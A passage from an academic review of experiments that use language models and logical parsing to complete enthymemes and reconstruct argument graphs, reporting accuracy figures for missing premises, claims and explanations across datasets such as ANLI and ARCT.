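The items in the first row are supposed to be incomplete, yet the program judged almost half of the ANLI items to be complete before anything was added. Merging letters is one likely cause. In Feng and Hunter's example, "a tiger is walking" and "a tiger is moving" become the same letter, so the program would also infer that a moving tiger is walking. The low scores in the second row are less clearly mistakes. In one ANLI item, Jane teaches the piano, none of her students had a lesson that day, and the claim is that she spent the morning drinking coffee and reading. The explanation is plausible, but the claim does not follow deductively.

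Generated premises can also change how two statements are related. In an example about a torn spider's web, the claim is that a large insect escaped recently. The program finds that the claim is supported if the added premise is that escaping prey tears webs, but finds no relation if the premise is that wind tears them. If the premise is that a small insect fled, the program reports a contradiction, although there may have been two insects.

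A later paper, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), fits formulas to existing graphs. Feng and Hunter took 420 pairs of statements from 112 short texts in which experts had marked support and attack. The pairs were divided equally between support, attack and no relation, and the language model was told which relation to explain. The program then had to recover the relation from the formulas alone. It was right for 42.6% of the pairs without added premises, about 51% with one and 55.5% with a chain of four, where guessing would give 33.3%. Even with a chain of four, the program failed to recover the relation for almost half of the pairs, although the language model had been told the relation.

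Some of the added premises are incomplete. To get from "landfills produce a lot of odor" to "landfills are bad for handling our trash", the model supplied "odor is a negative environmental impact". The argument still needs a rule that such an impact makes landfills a bad way to handle trash. The data also represent an attack on the link between two statements as a contradiction of one of them. This loses the distinction between Pollock's undercutting, which attacks the link, and Besnard and Hunter's, which contradicts the premises.

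Feng and Bikakis (2026), in *Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty*, study the easier problem of choosing between two given completions. The earlier pipeline often could not choose, because both candidates passed the entailment test or both failed. It tied on between 50% and 87% of the items, depending on the dataset. Their new method considers many ways of linking the letters of the premises to those of the claim. For each, it measures how much conflict arises if the claim is true and how much of the claim the premises already support, and it prefers the candidate with the better average. They compare it with a language model that judges the original sentences directly. These are the percentages of correct choices, with ties counting as half:

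| Task | Earlier pipeline | New method | Direct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing premise (ARCT) | 50.8 | 54.3 | 70.1 |
| Missing premise (CDED) | 59.4 | 74.8 | 80.0 |
| Missing claim (iDebate) | 60.5 | 63.7 | 72.5 |
| Missing claim (AAE2) | 49.9 | 55.9 | 70.6 |
| Missing explanation (ANLI) | 38.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 |

On two of the tasks, the logical method scores barely above the 50 expected by chance. Direct judgement scores higher on all five, even though the logical method uses the same language model to link its letters. The logical method's advantage is that one can inspect its formulas and links. Feng and Bikakis trace errors to the parser, to the rules that turn its graphs into formulas and to the links between letters.

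None of these three experiments uses a large language model to write the formulas. Feng and Bikakis cite systems that translate text for a solver in other reasoning problems, and some of these systems use the solver's feedback to correct the translation. The low scores may therefore be due more to these particular parsers and rules than to the difficulty of putting arguments into classical logic.
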